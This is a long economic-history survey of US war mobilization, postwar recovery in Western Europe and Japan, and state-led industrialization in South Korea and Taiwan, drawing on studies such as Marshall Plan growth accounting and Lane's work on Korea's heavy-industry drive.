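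War factories had also started out inefficient. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that in early 1943 they were only about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian factories had been in 1939. Part of their improvement therefore came from regaining efficiency lost in the rush to war production. Some of the productivity gains in shipbuilding came from more machinery or lower quality, and more than 100 Liberty ships sank within ten years because their welds failed.

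Ilzetzki's one piece of evidence for a lasting effect is that plants that had produced a great deal under tight capacity took out more patents in the decade after the war. Gordon may therefore be right about some firms, but Field's figures make a lasting gain across manufacturing unlikely.

### How people coped

Most civilians lived tolerably well. They had less sugar and coffee because the military needed the ships that carried them, but they ate more meat than before the war. They could not buy new cars or refrigerators. Rockoff agrees with the economic historian Robert Higgs that statistics showing people better off during the war than in the years after it are misleading, because official prices did not account for the black market or the decline in quality. The war killed about 400,000 American servicemen and women, but the conversion of the economy did not cause those deaths.

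Workers moved quickly to where the jobs were. The Pacific Coast gained 1.8 million people from other regions between April 1940 and November 1943, and by one estimate 780,000 people moved to the Los Angeles area in four years. A gunpowder plant in southern Indiana drew so many workers that a town of 800 grew to 15,000. Housing ran short, and many families lived in trailers or in rented rooms shared by workers on different shifts. The government controlled rents and set up a committee for congested production areas. In Detroit, where Black and white newcomers competed for housing, a riot in June 1943 killed 34 people.

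Women's share of the labour force rose from about a quarter in 1940 to more than a third by 1945. The federal government paid for child-care centres in war towns, which was new, but it ended the funding in 1946. Many women lost their factory jobs to returning men.

The worst failure was the treatment of Japanese Americans. In February 1942, ten weeks after Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove people from military areas. The army used it to force about 120,000 people of Japanese descent out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. About two thirds were American citizens, and the government charged none of them with a crime before confining them. Many lost farms and businesses.

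In Hawaii, where the military threat was greater but the economy depended on their labor, the authorities confined fewer than 2,000 of some 150,000 Japanese Americans. This makes it hard to defend the mass removal from the West Coast as a military necessity. The Supreme Court upheld the removal in December 1944, but ruled the same day that the government could not keep holding citizens it accepted as loyal. Congress apologized and paid compensation in 1988, 46 years after the removal order. The United States did badly at protecting rights, even though it had elections and independent courts throughout.

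### Demobilization and the GI Bill

Many people expected the Depression to return when war orders stopped. By Ilzetzki's figures, total government purchases fell from 44 percent of GDP in 1945 to 16 percent in 1948, yet unemployment stayed low. People had saved money during the war and wanted the cars and appliances they had gone without.

Price controls collapsed in disorder. Unions had promised not to strike during the war, and they felt the government had held down wages more strictly than prices. When the war ended, autoworkers, steelworkers, miners and railway workers went on strike. To end the strikes, the government allowed wage and price increases, which undermined its own rules. Ranchers kept cattle off the market until the government stopped controlling meat prices, and the resulting shortages angered shoppers.

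Help for veterans worked better because Congress had prepared it in advance. The Servicemen's Readjustment Act, or GI Bill, became law in June 1944, 14 months before Japan surrendered. It offered unemployment pay for up to a year, tuition and living costs for students, and government guarantees for home and business loans. About 2.2 million veterans used it to attend college, and millions more trained for a trade. Congress had learned from the aftermath of the First World War, when it put off paying veterans a promised bonus and the army drove protesting veterans out of Washington in 1932. The institutional lag was 12 years, measured from that confrontation. The Act helped Black veterans much less, especially in the South, because local officials, banks and segregated colleges controlled access to its benefits.

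The factories had a smaller long-run effect than their cost suggests. Estimates of how much of the wartime plant was usable in peacetime range from 15 to 75 percent, and the historian Paul Koistinen thinks a quarter to a third is most realistic. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2025) compares counties that received a new war plant with counties that did not, from 1920 to 1990. It finds that a plant raised local manufacturing productivity by about 10 percent, after adjusting for how the counties differed before the war. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect is negative.

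They then used a model of trade and migration between counties to simulate the country without the plants. The plants raised workers' welfare by only 0.581 percent nationally, with the largest gain in the already industrial Northeast and the smallest in the South. Doubling the local effect would raise the national figure to about 1.2 percent. The model leaves out capital investment and new inventions, which the war may also have changed.

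### Limits of the case

Rockoff attributes much of the success to a political consensus that only a major war has produced in the United States. Congress had fought over a deficit of 2.8 percent of GDP in 1939, but it accepted far larger ones after Pearl Harbor. The Justice Department settled a lawsuit against oil companies on easy terms so that they would build pipelines. Residents near the atomic-weapons site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could not stop the government from taking their land. Most people expected the war to end within a few years, which made it easier to accept rationing and postpone buying a new car. Support for the controls was weakening by 1945.

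The United States was also rich, and no enemy bombed its factories, whereas Western Europe and Japan had to rebuild after the war before they could grow. Carmakers were used to tearing out production lines for each year's new models. Most importantly, engineers mostly knew what they had to make. Allied and German firms had already developed the synthetic rubber that the government chose, and pipelines and cargo ships were familiar technology.

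The atomic bomb was the main exception. Physicists understood the principle in 1939, but nobody knew how to build one. The government paid several teams to try different methods at the same time and spent about $2 billion in all. Scientists tested a bomb in July 1945, about two and a half years after work began at the laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico. The government again paid to reduce firms' risk in 2020, when it ordered COVID-19 vaccines before trials had shown that they worked.

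## Rebuilding Western Europe and Japan after 1945

Japan and the countries of Western Europe had to repair cities, railways and currencies after the war before they could grow. Most passed their prewar income within about a decade, then kept growing faster than they ever had. This later growth was a transformation because it moved their economies to a new path, whereas reconstruction only returns an economy to its earlier one.

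In Maddison's older series, Japan's income per person was about 41 percent of the American level in 1940, 20 percent in 1950 and 69 percent in 1973. Regaining the 1940 level accounts for a little over two fifths of the rise after 1950. The share of Japanese workers in farming, forestry and fishing fell from nearly half in 1950 to about a quarter in 1965, a faster shift out of these jobs than in the Soviet Union of the 1930s.

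The table shows this growth alongside American aid. The aid figures come from Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*, and the growth rates come from Maddison's older series. The years of recovery are approximate.

| | Marshall aid, 1948–1951 | Prewar income per person regained | Growth a year, 1950–1973 | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $2.8 billion, 1.8% of GDP | did not fall below it | 2.4% | 29 |
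| France | $2.4 billion, 2.2% | 1949 | 4.0% | 18 |
| Italy | $1.3 billion, 2.3% | 1950 or 1951 | 5.0% | 14 |
| West Germany | $1.3 billion, 1.5% | about 1952 | 5.0% | 14 |
| Japan | none (separate American relief) | about 1956 | 8.1% | 9 |

### Why bombed cities came back

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities and destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical one. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least 80,000 people. To find out whether such damage lasted, Davis and Weinstein studied 303 cities in 2002, about 80 percent of which the bombing had barely touched. Their basic equation is:

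growth of a city, 1947–1960 = constant + b × growth of the city, 1940–1947

The estimate of *b* used only the part of the wartime population change that deaths and destroyed buildings could predict, so that it would measure the effect of bombing. If *b* is 0, a bombed city never regains its lost population relative to other cities, and if *b* is −1, it regains all of it. The estimate was −1.05. After allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical city had therefore fully recovered its relative size within 20 years.

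In the worst-hit cities, government reconstruction spending accounted for less than one percentage point of growth that totalled 55 to 96 percent between 1947 and 1960. Even Hiroshima, which lost more than 20 percent of its people, returned to its prewar trend. In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found that the city's layout recovered within five years, which they attribute to the advantage firms and residents gain from being near one another. In their model, the old centre might also never have recovered, so people's expectation that it would may have mattered.

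Davis and Weinstein compared Japanese cities with one another and measured population rather than income, so we can learn little from their results about how fast the whole country recovered. Research described in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* found that bombed cities in West Germany regained their population much as Japan's did, but those in East Germany did not, which suggests that recovery was not automatic.

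### How much the Marshall Plan added

In 1947 Europe needed far more imported food, fuel and materials than it could pay for. That June the American Secretary of State, George Marshall, proposed an aid programme, and the United States transferred $12.5 billion between 1948 and 1951. This was a little over 1 percent of American output and averaged about 2 percent of the recipients' GDP. Food, animal feed and fertilizer made up 26 percent of the shipments, and machinery and vehicles only 12 percent.

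The United States shipped the goods, and each government paid the value of the goods in its own currency into a "counterpart fund", which it could spend only with American approval. France, Italy and West Germany used most of their funds on production, such as power stations, railways and mines. Britain used 97 percent of its fund to reduce the national debt.

Growth accounting gives an upper limit on how much the aid could have raised growth by adding to capital. If a country invested all of it, investment would have risen by 2 percent of GDP. The capital stock was worth about two years' output, so it would have grown about 1 percentage point a year faster. With a weight of 0.35 on capital, output growth would have risen by 0.35 percentage points.

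In the most careful estimate, by Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan, each dollar of Marshall Plan aid raised investment by only 36 cents, and aid raised growth by 0.3 percentage points a year. This is close to the upper limit because they found that investment had an unusually large effect on growth. With the effect economists usually assume, the same investment would have added only about 0.13 points. Aid could have mattered more than this by relieving shortages, but even without American coal, Europe's GDP would have been at most 3 percent lower.

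### Conditions and capital

De Long and Eichengreen argued in 1993 that the conditions attached to the aid mattered more than the money. They called the plan "History's Most Successful Structural Adjustment Program", after the World Bank loans that require governments to change their policies. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Aid made it easier to end inflation. Governments were printing money because no group would accept higher taxes or lower spending. Aid worth 2 percent of GDP reduced the sacrifice and so made a compromise easier, especially in France and Italy.
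2. Recipients signed treaties that committed them to stable finances and freer trade, including trade with West Germany.
3. The plan supported a bargain between workers and employers, in which unions held back wage claims and firms invested their profits.

The European Payments Union of 1950, which American aid helped to fund, made it easier for Western European countries to trade with one another. European currencies were not convertible, so if Italy sold West Germany goods worth 100 and bought only 60, it could not use the surplus to pay France. Each pair of countries therefore tended to limit trade in both directions to the smaller amount, 60 in this case. The Union added up each member's surpluses and deficits with the others and gave credit to members that were temporarily short. By 1958 trade within Western Europe was 2.3 times its 1950 level. Crafts cites an estimate that economic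 integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20 percent by the mid-1970s.

Crafts accepts that these indirect effects were probably larger than the direct ones, but he doubts that the United States had as much power as the argument requires. It wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to survive, so it could not credibly threaten to withhold their counterpart funds. It made no serious attempt to stop Britain from nationalizing industries. The Payments Union was a compromise, because the Americans had wanted a customs union with freely convertible currencies.

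Europe might also have opened its trade without the plan. In *Reassessing the Moral Economy of Post-war Reconstruction*, Tooze considers the devaluations of September 1949 the most important single step towards ending the dollar shortage. Spain, which the plan excluded, opened its economy in 1959, and the reforms raised its growth by almost 1 percentage point a year. The plan may therefore have brought freer trade forward by some years, a much smaller effect than causing the boom.

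### American management in Italian firms

The United States also tried to export its business methods. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) studies a programme in Italy that, from 1952 to 1958, paid for managers to train at American firms and helped other companies buy advanced American machines with subsidized loans.

Ambitious firms were probably more likely to apply, so comparing participants with all other firms would exaggerate the benefit. Giorcelli identified 6,065 eligible firms in five pilot regions. The American government then unexpectedly cut the budget, which excluded some firms that had wanted to take part. Giorcelli compared these firms with those that received help, and tracked both groups for twenty years.

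Firms that had sent managers to the United States were more likely to survive than the excluded firms, sold more and were more productive, and the advantage lasted for at least 15 years. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. This is probably because machines age and competitors can buy newer ones, while a firm can keep using and improving a way of organizing work. The two kinds of help worked better together than separately.

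The Italian comparison is stronger evidence than the programme's own claims. James Silberman, who had launched the training effort, later wrote that productivity gains of 25 to 50 percent were common after a study tour, but nobody had used a control group. Giorcelli's *Closing the Productivity Gap with the US* reports that participants in four countries claimed gains of 5 to 10 percent a year. The Italian comparison still cannot show how much the training added to national growth. The trained firms may have taken some of their extra sales from the excluded firms, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the gain to Italy.

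### How West Germany shared its losses

In 1947 factories in the western zones of Germany produced only about a third as much as in 1938. Money had lost much of its use because shops had little to sell at the official prices. In June 1948 the three Western occupying powers replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark. Wages and rents converted one for one, but savers ended up with 6.50 new marks for every 100 old ones, while factory owners kept their factories.

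The currency reform could also have made debtors rich. According to Hauser's study of German burden-sharing, *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche* (2011), the authorities cut mortgage lenders' claims by 90 percent but still made borrowers owe the full number in new marks. A landlord who had owed 10,000 Reichsmarks therefore owed 10,000 new marks. The lender received 1,000 of these, and the other 9,000 went to a public fund for people whom the war had ruined.

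Hughes, in *Shouldering the Burdens of Defeat*, counts well over a third of West Germans as war-damaged, including expellees, savers and people who had lost their homes to bombs. German politicians wanted to compensate them at the same time as the currency reform, but the Allies refused. The Emergency Aid Act of 1949 provided interim aid, funded by an annual levy that was generally 3 percent of the taxable value of property. The levy raised 6.3 billion marks in three years, or 2.4 to 2.7 percent of national income a year. West Germans thus transferred more to one another than they received from the Marshall Plan, though the country also received other American aid.

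The Equalization of Burdens Act of 1952 made the arrangement permanent. It charged people half the value of the property they had owned just after the currency reform, above an allowance, but let them pay over 30 years, so most could pay from income without selling their property. Parliament had argued over whether to compensate people in proportion to their losses or according to need, and settled on a mixture. The table gives the 1961 rates and the payments calculated from them.

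| Loss (Reichsmarks) | Share compensated | Payment (Deutsche Marks) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 | 100% | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 25% | 25,000 |
| just over 1 million | 6.5% | about 65,000 |

Compensation for lost property came to 43 billion marks, equal to about 19 percent of households' net wealth in 1950, and pensions cost even more. But officials needed years to verify claims, and many people received their money only in the 1960s or later. Building costs rose in the meantime. Ten thousand marks paid for 3,808 cubic metres of new building in 1950 but only 573 in 1990. Interest of 4 percent from 1953 made up for part of the loss in value.

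Hauser argues that the payments restored much of the prewar distribution of wealth, since people who had owned more received more. Albers, Bartels and Schularick, in *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895-2018*, count the postwar wealth taxes among the forces that most reduced wealth inequality in twentieth-century Germany. The two findings are compatible because the law reduced the largest fortunes while returning some property to the former middle class.

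### The expellees

By 1950, about 8 million Germans driven from Eastern Europe by the war were living in West Germany. Estimates of deaths in the flight and expulsions range from about 500,000 to 2 million. Politicians feared that the survivors' poverty would feed extremism, as poverty had before 1933. That did not happen, and by 1957 the expellees' own party had lost its seats in the national parliament.

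The expellees' economic integration took longer than this political calm suggests. Bauer, Braun and Kvasnicka (2013), in *The Economic Integration of Forced Migrants*, compared them with similar native West Germans. After 25 years the expellees still tended to have lower incomes and were less likely to own a house or run a business. Their children lagged in much the same way. But former farm workers earned more than comparable natives, because displacement had pushed them out of badly paid agricultural work.

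The Federal Expellee Law of 1953 offered tax credits and cheap loans and recognized qualifications from the lost territories. *Forced Migration and the Effects of an Integration Policy in Post-WWII Germany* (Falck, Heblich and Link, 2012) compared the expellees' employment before and after the law with that of natives and of refugees from East Germany, and found no evidence that the law worked. The boom created jobs for almost everyone and probably did more for the expellees than any law, as some historians of the burden-sharing law also believe.

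The places that took in expellees seem to have benefited in the long run. The American zone admitted many refugees before 1949, while the neighboring French zone restricted their entry. In a study summarized by the Cato Institute, Antonio Ciccone and Jan Nimczik found that productivity, wages and incomes are higher today in municipalities that were more exposed to the arrivals. They attribute this to the advantages of denser settlement. The expellees themselves could thus lose while later residents gained, which an average for the whole region would not show.

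### Wages and welfare

Workers in much of Western Europe accepted smaller wage rises than they could have demanded, and firms invested the profits. Either side could gain by breaking this bargain. Unions could demand more once the new machines were in place, and owners could pay themselves the profits instead of investing them. Governments reduced these risks by limiting the movement of capital abroad and expanding welfare. West Germany gave workers seats on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies in 1951 and linked pensions to wages in 1957.

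Countries where unions and employers negotiated for whole industries invested more and grew faster. But Sweden, which received little Marshall aid, had built such institutions on its own. In Italy, wages stayed low mainly because poor farm workers kept moving to the cities. The bargain between unions and employers was also fragile, and it broke down in many countries around 1970.

### Japan under occupation

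The American occupation of 1945–1952 changed Japan's institutions more deeply than the Marshall Plan changed Europe's. It gave women the vote, legalized trade unions and began to break up the *zaibatsu*, family-owned groups of banks and industrial companies. The constitution of 1947 made the cabinet answer to parliament and renounced war, which ended the independence the army had held under the Meiji constitution. Most of the civil service stayed in place because the Americans governed through it.

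Under a law of 1946, the Japanese government bought all the farmland of absentee landlords and most of what other landlords rented out above about one hectare, and sold it to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 46 percent in 1945 to about 10 percent by 1950. The landlords received government bonds, as the samurai had in 1876, but inflation soon made the landlords' bonds nearly worthless. The new owners had a stake in political order, but farms remained tiny, and it is unclear how much the reform itself raised output. South Korea and Taiwan carried out similar reforms soon afterwards.

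The inflation that ruined Japan's landlords ended in 1949. Wholesale prices had risen about sixtyfold since 1945, partly because a state bank was lending newly created money to industry. Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker who had also worked on plans for Germany's currency reform, stopped the loans, balanced the budget and fixed the exchange rate at 360 yen to the dollar. Firms and the national railways laid off many workers, and Japan was heading into a recession when the Korean War began in June 1950. American military orders then revived industry. Because the orders came so soon, it is hard to know whether Dodge's policy would have produced growth on its own.

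### Why growth outlasted the repairs

Skills and institutions that survived the war explain a large part of the recovery. Western Europe had engineers, working legal systems and long experience with markets, and Japan had schools, banks and ministries that dated from the Meiji period. But Japan already had most of these in the 1930s, when it was not growing at 8 percent a year. So they explain the return to the prewar growth path better than the faster growth that followed.

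The gap in income with the United States fits the later growth better. Britain had about 70 percent of American income per person in 1950 and grew slowest, while Japan, at 20 percent, had the most technology to copy. Being behind was not enough, since much of Latin America was also behind and did not catch up. American policy made copying easier by opening markets, sponsoring Japan's entry into world trade agreements in 1955 and providing military protection. The savings on defence had a limited effect. If Japan had spent another 5 percent of GDP on its military and cut investment by the same amount, its growth would have been about 0.9 points a year lower than the actual 8.1 percent, by the same arithmetic as for Marshall aid.

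The economist Mancur Olson proposed in 1982 that defeat helped by destroying the cartels, unions and landed interests that had blocked change. The ranking in the table fits his theory, since the three defeated countries grew fastest. But they were also the poorest of the five in 1950, so simple catch-up would predict the same order. The changes were also partly reversed, as many of the people the Americans had purged in Japan returned to public life in the early 1950s and much of Germany's prewar property structure came back. Japan's land reform is the best evidence for his view.

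Marshall aid achieved the least relative to its size in Britain, which received more of it than any other country. Teams of British managers and workers visited American factories and reported on what they saw, but Stephen Broadberry and Crafts found that industries with such a report did not raise their productivity faster than others. They blame unions strong enough to resist new methods and competition too weak to drive out inefficient firms, problems that study tours could not fix.

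Aid to poor countries has an even weaker record. Crafts cites a review of many studies that found no increase in growth on average. He attributes the Marshall Plan's better results to the competent governments and market institutions its recipients already had. People who call for a "Marshall Plan for Africa" usually assume much more money than Europe received, and they leave out the conditions attached to Marshall aid.

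## South Korea and Taiwan under state-led industrialization, 1950 to 1990

South Korea and Taiwan were much poorer in 1950 than the countries that received Marshall aid. South Korea was at war, and Taiwan's government had just lost the rest of China. Both then grew about as fast as Japan. Sarel's *Growth in East Asia* (1995) calculated that the average Korean in 1990 was 638 percent richer than their parents had been in 1960, compared with 72 percent for people outside Asia. That is 6.9 percent a year, a little below the World Bank's figure of 7.7 percent. According to Mao and Schive's *Agricultural and Industrial Development in Taiwan*, farming's share of jobs in Taiwan fell from 56 percent around 1950 to 13.7 percent in 1988. That share halved about every 19 years, slightly faster than in the Soviet Union of the 1930s.

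### What was in place by 1960

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and Korea from 1910 to 1945. The political scientist Atul Kohli argued in 1994 that South Korea's later success had Japanese roots. In his account, colonial rule created a bureaucracy that reached into every village, tied business to the state's production plans and kept workers under police control, and South Korea's military government revived this arrangement after 1961. Stephan Haggard, David Kang and Chung-in Moon replied in 1997 that too much had happened between 1945 and 1961. Japanese managers had gone home, the Korean War had destroyed much of the industry, and the government of the 1950s had used its powers to favour its friends. North Korea is also a problem for Kohli's argument, because it inherited the same colonial institutions and most of the heavy industry but ended up poor.

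Other foundations were more recent. By 1960 most South Korean children went to primary school, compared with about half in 1945. American aid paid for roughly 70 percent of South Korea's imports between 1953 and 1962, making the country far more dependent on aid than any Marshall Plan country had been.

Both governments also took land from landlords. South Korea's law of 1950 limited holdings to about 3 hectares, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 65 percent in 1945 to less than 10 percent in 1951. As in Japan, inflation destroyed most of the value of the bonds landlords received for their land.

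Taiwan's reform is better studied. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist Party had taken over the island in 1945, and in 1947 its troops killed thousands of people to crush an uprising. The party owed little to the island's landlords and needed support in the countryside, where it had lost the mainland to the Communists. Kim and Wang (2024), in *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961*, describe three phases:

1. In 1949 the government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the harvest. Rents had averaged about 57 percent in a 1948 survey.
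2. From 1951 it sold public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese sugar companies, to the farmers who worked it.
3. From 1953 it broke up larger private holdings and sold them to the tenants, a policy known as "land to the tiller". Landlords received bonds or shares in state companies, both worth less than the land.

Rice yields in Taiwan rose more than 40 percent between 1950 and 1961, and economists long gave land reform much of the credit. Kim and Wang compared about 250 townships before and after the reform. Selling public land raised yields, probably because farmers no longer had to grow sugar and could plant a second rice crop. The sales explain at most a sixth of the increase. Breaking up private estates had no effect on yields, and it may have left farms too small to support a family. It also pushed women out of farming and into manufacturing.

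Huang (2015), in *Taiwan's Exaggerated Land Reform, and the Related Ideological Struggle*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He points out that the land-to-the-tiller program affected only a fifth of private farmland and that farm output had been rising throughout the century. The reform also gave hundreds of thousands of families a reason to accept the regime, and these findings do not rule out that political effect.

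### Cheap credit in return for exports

General Park Chung Hee nationalized South Korea's commercial banks in 1961, the year he took power. This gave him the main tool of a developmental state, control over who could borrow. In the 1960s firms had to export in return for credit, and they gained or lost support in roughly these steps:

1. Officials set yearly export targets for industries and large firms, and Park reviewed progress at a monthly meeting.
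2. A firm with a foreign order took the buyer's letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay on delivery, to its own bank. The bank had to lend it a fixed sum for every dollar of the order. In the late 1960s these loans cost about 6 percent a year, while ordinary bank loans cost about 25 percent.
3. The firm imported its materials free of duty, made the goods and shipped them.
4. If it met its target, it could expect more loans, import licences and permission to borrow abroad.
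5. If it fell short, the banks could refuse to renew its loans and the tax office could audit it. Few firms could survive on other sources of credit, which cost 30 to 40 percent a year in the 1970s.

An export order was hard to fake, because a foreign buyer had to want the product at the price. Soviet planners had no such check on what their managers reported. But a Korean firm could sell abroad at a loss and recover the money from customers at home, who had little choice because of import barriers. The government's punishment of firms was also sometimes political. In 1985 it let the Kukje group, one of the country's largest, collapse by cutting off its credit, and many Koreans believed it did so because the group's chairman had given too little money to the president's causes.

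Savers in South Korea paid for part of the cheap credit. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) describes a presidential decree of August 1972 that cancelled every contract on the informal loan market and capped interest on the reported loans at 8 percent. This rescued indebted firms at the expense of their lenders. The loans were worth 30 percent of the country's domestic credit.

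South Korea concentrated its support on the *chaebol*, family-controlled conglomerates such as Hyundai and Samsung. *From catch-up to frontier* (2024) adds that the government supported several rivals in each market, so they had to compete with one another. By 1984 the ten largest had sales equal to about two thirds of the country's output, though this overstates their share because sales count the same parts several times over.

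Taiwan's Nationalists feared that rich Taiwanese businessmen would fund an opposition, so the state kept ownership of the banks, steel, oil and electricity. Exporters got cheap loans and refunds of import duty, but most were small firms that relied on family savings and informal lenders. In 1971 about half of manufacturing took place in rural areas. Taiwan's economy grew as fast as South Korea's, so conglomerates were not essential to rapid growth.

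### The heavy and chemical industry drive

Until 1973 South Korea gave export incentives to all industries on nearly equal terms. That January Park announced a drive to build up six of them: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. His reasons were mostly military. President Richard Nixon had said in 1969 that America's Asian allies should defend themselves, and by 1971 he had withdrawn about a third of the American troops in South Korea. The country had no arms industry, while North Korea had been building one for a decade.

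In 1969 the World Bank refused to finance a South Korean steel mill because it judged that the country had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that it could use its workers and money better elsewhere. The government later guaranteed selected firms' foreign loans under its heavy and chemical industry drive. Choi and Levchenko put these loans at 17 percent of the country's 1972 GDP. After inflation, the interest on them was about 1 percent a year. Only 9 percent of the firms in their data ever received one.

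Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, measured the effect by comparing the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. If T is the average output of the targeted industries and N that of the others, both in logarithms, the effect in a given year is:

effect = (T in that year − T in 1972) − (N in that year − N in 1972)

The calculation assumes that without the drive, targeted and other industries would have grown at the same pace, as they did before 1973. Averaged over the years after the drive began, output rose 128 percent more in the targeted industries, and value added per worker 17 percent more. Their relative prices were about 10 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Employment rose 64 percent more in the detailed data but only 32 percent more when Lane grouped industries into broader categories.

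The drive also helped industries that bought the targeted products. For each additional percentage point of its output's value that an industry spent on these products, it produced about 4.4 percent more and charged about 0.5 percent less. However, prices in such industries had begun to converge with those in other industries before 1973. Industries that sold to the targeted ones gained little, perhaps because the planners had chosen products near the start of the supply chain.

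These industries might have grown without state support, since the planners largely copied Japan's list. Lane therefore compared South Korea with countries at a similar level of development and found that its targeted products were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage. The steel refusal also suggests that outsiders did not expect this growth. However, the detailed data begin only in 1970, so they give a short record of how the industries grew before the drive. Lane also does not estimate what the drive cost.

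Kim, Lee and Shin (2021), in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*, are less favourable. They compared individual plants and also found that output grew much faster in the targeted industries and regions, but total factor productivity (TFP) did not. Misallocation of resources held TFP back. If one plant could earn 20 percent on another machine and its neighbour only 5 percent, moving a machine to the first plant would raise total output without new investment. Such gaps in returns widened during the drive, especially among new plants. Lane does find slightly higher TFP in targeted plants after 1979, by 0 to 6 percent, so the two studies disagree more about the size of the productivity gain than about output growth.

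Choi and Levchenko followed South Korean firms for 30 years, comparing those in targeted industries with others, inside and outside nine places that the government had chosen for industrial complexes. A firm that received twice as much subsidized credit in 1973–1979 grew 8.3 percentage points more between 1982 and 2009, or about 0.3 points a year. They attribute this to learning by doing, because cheap loans let firms produce more early on and gain experience sooner. In their model, South Koreans would have been 3 to 4 percent worse off without the government's 1970s industrial drive, even after allowing for the harm to firms that received no loans.

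This gain is lasting but tiny next to a rise in income of more than 600 percent. It is also uncertain, because sales growth to 2009 can be measured only for firms that survived until then. In addition, in estimates that account for the effects of subsidized neighbours, the choice of places and industries only weakly predicts which firms got loans.

The model also has only two periods, so it cannot easily represent the crisis in which the drive ended. Oil prices doubled in 1979, and in October Park's intelligence chief shot him dead. In 1980 the harvest failed, inflation came close to 30 percent and output fell for the first time since the 1950s. New machinery plants stood largely idle, and the government forced conglomerates to merge or swap businesses. Taiwan also imported its oil but kept growing, which suggests that South Korea's debts and excess capacity made the crisis worse. By 1983,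 however, heavy and chemical products made up more than half of manufactured exports, as the planners had intended.

### Investment or productivity?

Young argued in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994) that the region's productivity growth was not unusual. A larger share of the population had gone to work, workers were better educated, and many had left farming. After adjusting for these changes, output per worker outside farming grew only 3 to 4 percent a year. Investment had also doubled, tripled or even quadrupled as a share of GDP, and subtracting its effect left growth in total factor productivity within the normal range for rich and Latin American countries. A table by the economists Kim and Lau, reproduced in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, shows a similar pattern.

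| | Years | GDP growth a year | Share from technical progress | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | 8.6% | 14% | 1.2 |
| Taiwan | 1953–1990 | 8.7% | 15% | 1.3 |
| Japan | 1957–1990 | 6.7% | 46% | 3.1 |
| West Germany | 1960–1990 | 3.2% | 71% | 2.3 |
| United States | 1948–1990 | 3.1% | 49% | 1.5 |

The result depends on official investment figures, which may be wrong. Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia*, avoided them by using what capital and labour earned. All output goes to one or the other, so if r is the return on capital, w the real wage and α the weight on capital, growth accounting can be rewritten as:

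TFP growth = α × growth of r + (1 − α) × growth of w

If a country only accumulates machines, each new one adds less output, so the return on capital falls and offsets much of the rise in wages when total factor productivity (TFP) growth is calculated. If the return holds steady while wages rise, the country must be using its resources more productively. For example, with weights of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labor, a return that falls 2 percent a year and wages that rise 5 percent a year imply annual TFP growth of −0.6 + 3.5 = 2.9 percent.

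Hsieh's estimates matched the conventional ones for South Korea but were 1 percentage point a year higher for Taiwan and more than 2 points higher for Singapore, where the return on capital had not fallen despite the huge investment recorded in the official accounts. Young's case is therefore strong for South Korea, weaker for Taiwan and doubtful for Singapore.

The economist Paul Krugman used Young's work in 1994 to compare East Asia with the Soviet Union, which had also grown by adding capital and labour. But South Korean wages rose quickly, while Soviet households ate less. The main purpose of the state's credit policy was to raise investment, so the policy could have succeeded even though TFP growth was ordinary. Growth accounting also cannot cleanly separate the effects of technology and investment. Better technology makes new machines more profitable and so attracts investment, but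 the method attributes the resulting growth to capital.

### Who paid

Factory workers in South Korea averaged more than 50 hours a week into the 1980s, and well over 1,000 people a year died in workplace accidents. Women, who made most of the early exports, earned less than half as much as men. Park Chung-hee dissolved the unions in 1961 and rebuilt them under the supervision of his intelligence agency. In 1970 Chun Tae-il, a 22-year-old garment worker, burned himself to death in Seoul to protest that employers ignored the labour law. Two years later Park rewrote the constitution so he could stay in office indefinitely.

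Taiwan was under martial law from 1949 to 1987. Strikes and new parties were illegal, and military courts imprisoned tens of thousands of people and executed more than a thousand.

After Park's death, General Chun Doo-hwan seized control of the army in December 1979 and extended martial law to the whole country in May 1980. When students in the southwestern city of Gwangju protested, paratroopers beat and shot them. Residents took up arms and drove the soldiers out, but the army retook the city nine days after the protests began. Official figures put the civilian dead at about 165, but many Koreans believe more died. The region also had an economic grievance, because eight of the nine places chosen for the heavy industry drive were in Gyeongsang, Park's home region in the southeast, and only one was in Jeolla, the region around Gwangju.

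Mass protests in June 1987, after police had tortured a student to death, forced Chun's government to accept direct presidential elections. Thousands of strikes followed that summer, and manufacturing wages rose rapidly for several years. Taiwan ended martial law in July 1987 but did not hold a direct presidential election until 1996. Incomes grew quickly under both dictatorships and kept growing after them, so growth in general did not depend on repression. Repression may have helped hold down wages in the early export industries.

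### Compressed modernity

The South Korean sociologist Chang Kyung-sup uses the term "compressed modernity" for a society in which changes that took centuries elsewhere happen within decades, so that old and new ways of life exist side by side. In his account, the South Korean state spent its money on industry and left families to pay for schooling, care and old age. In government surveys, the share of South Koreans who thought looking after elderly parents was the family's job later fell from about 90 percent in 1998 to 27 percent in 2018.

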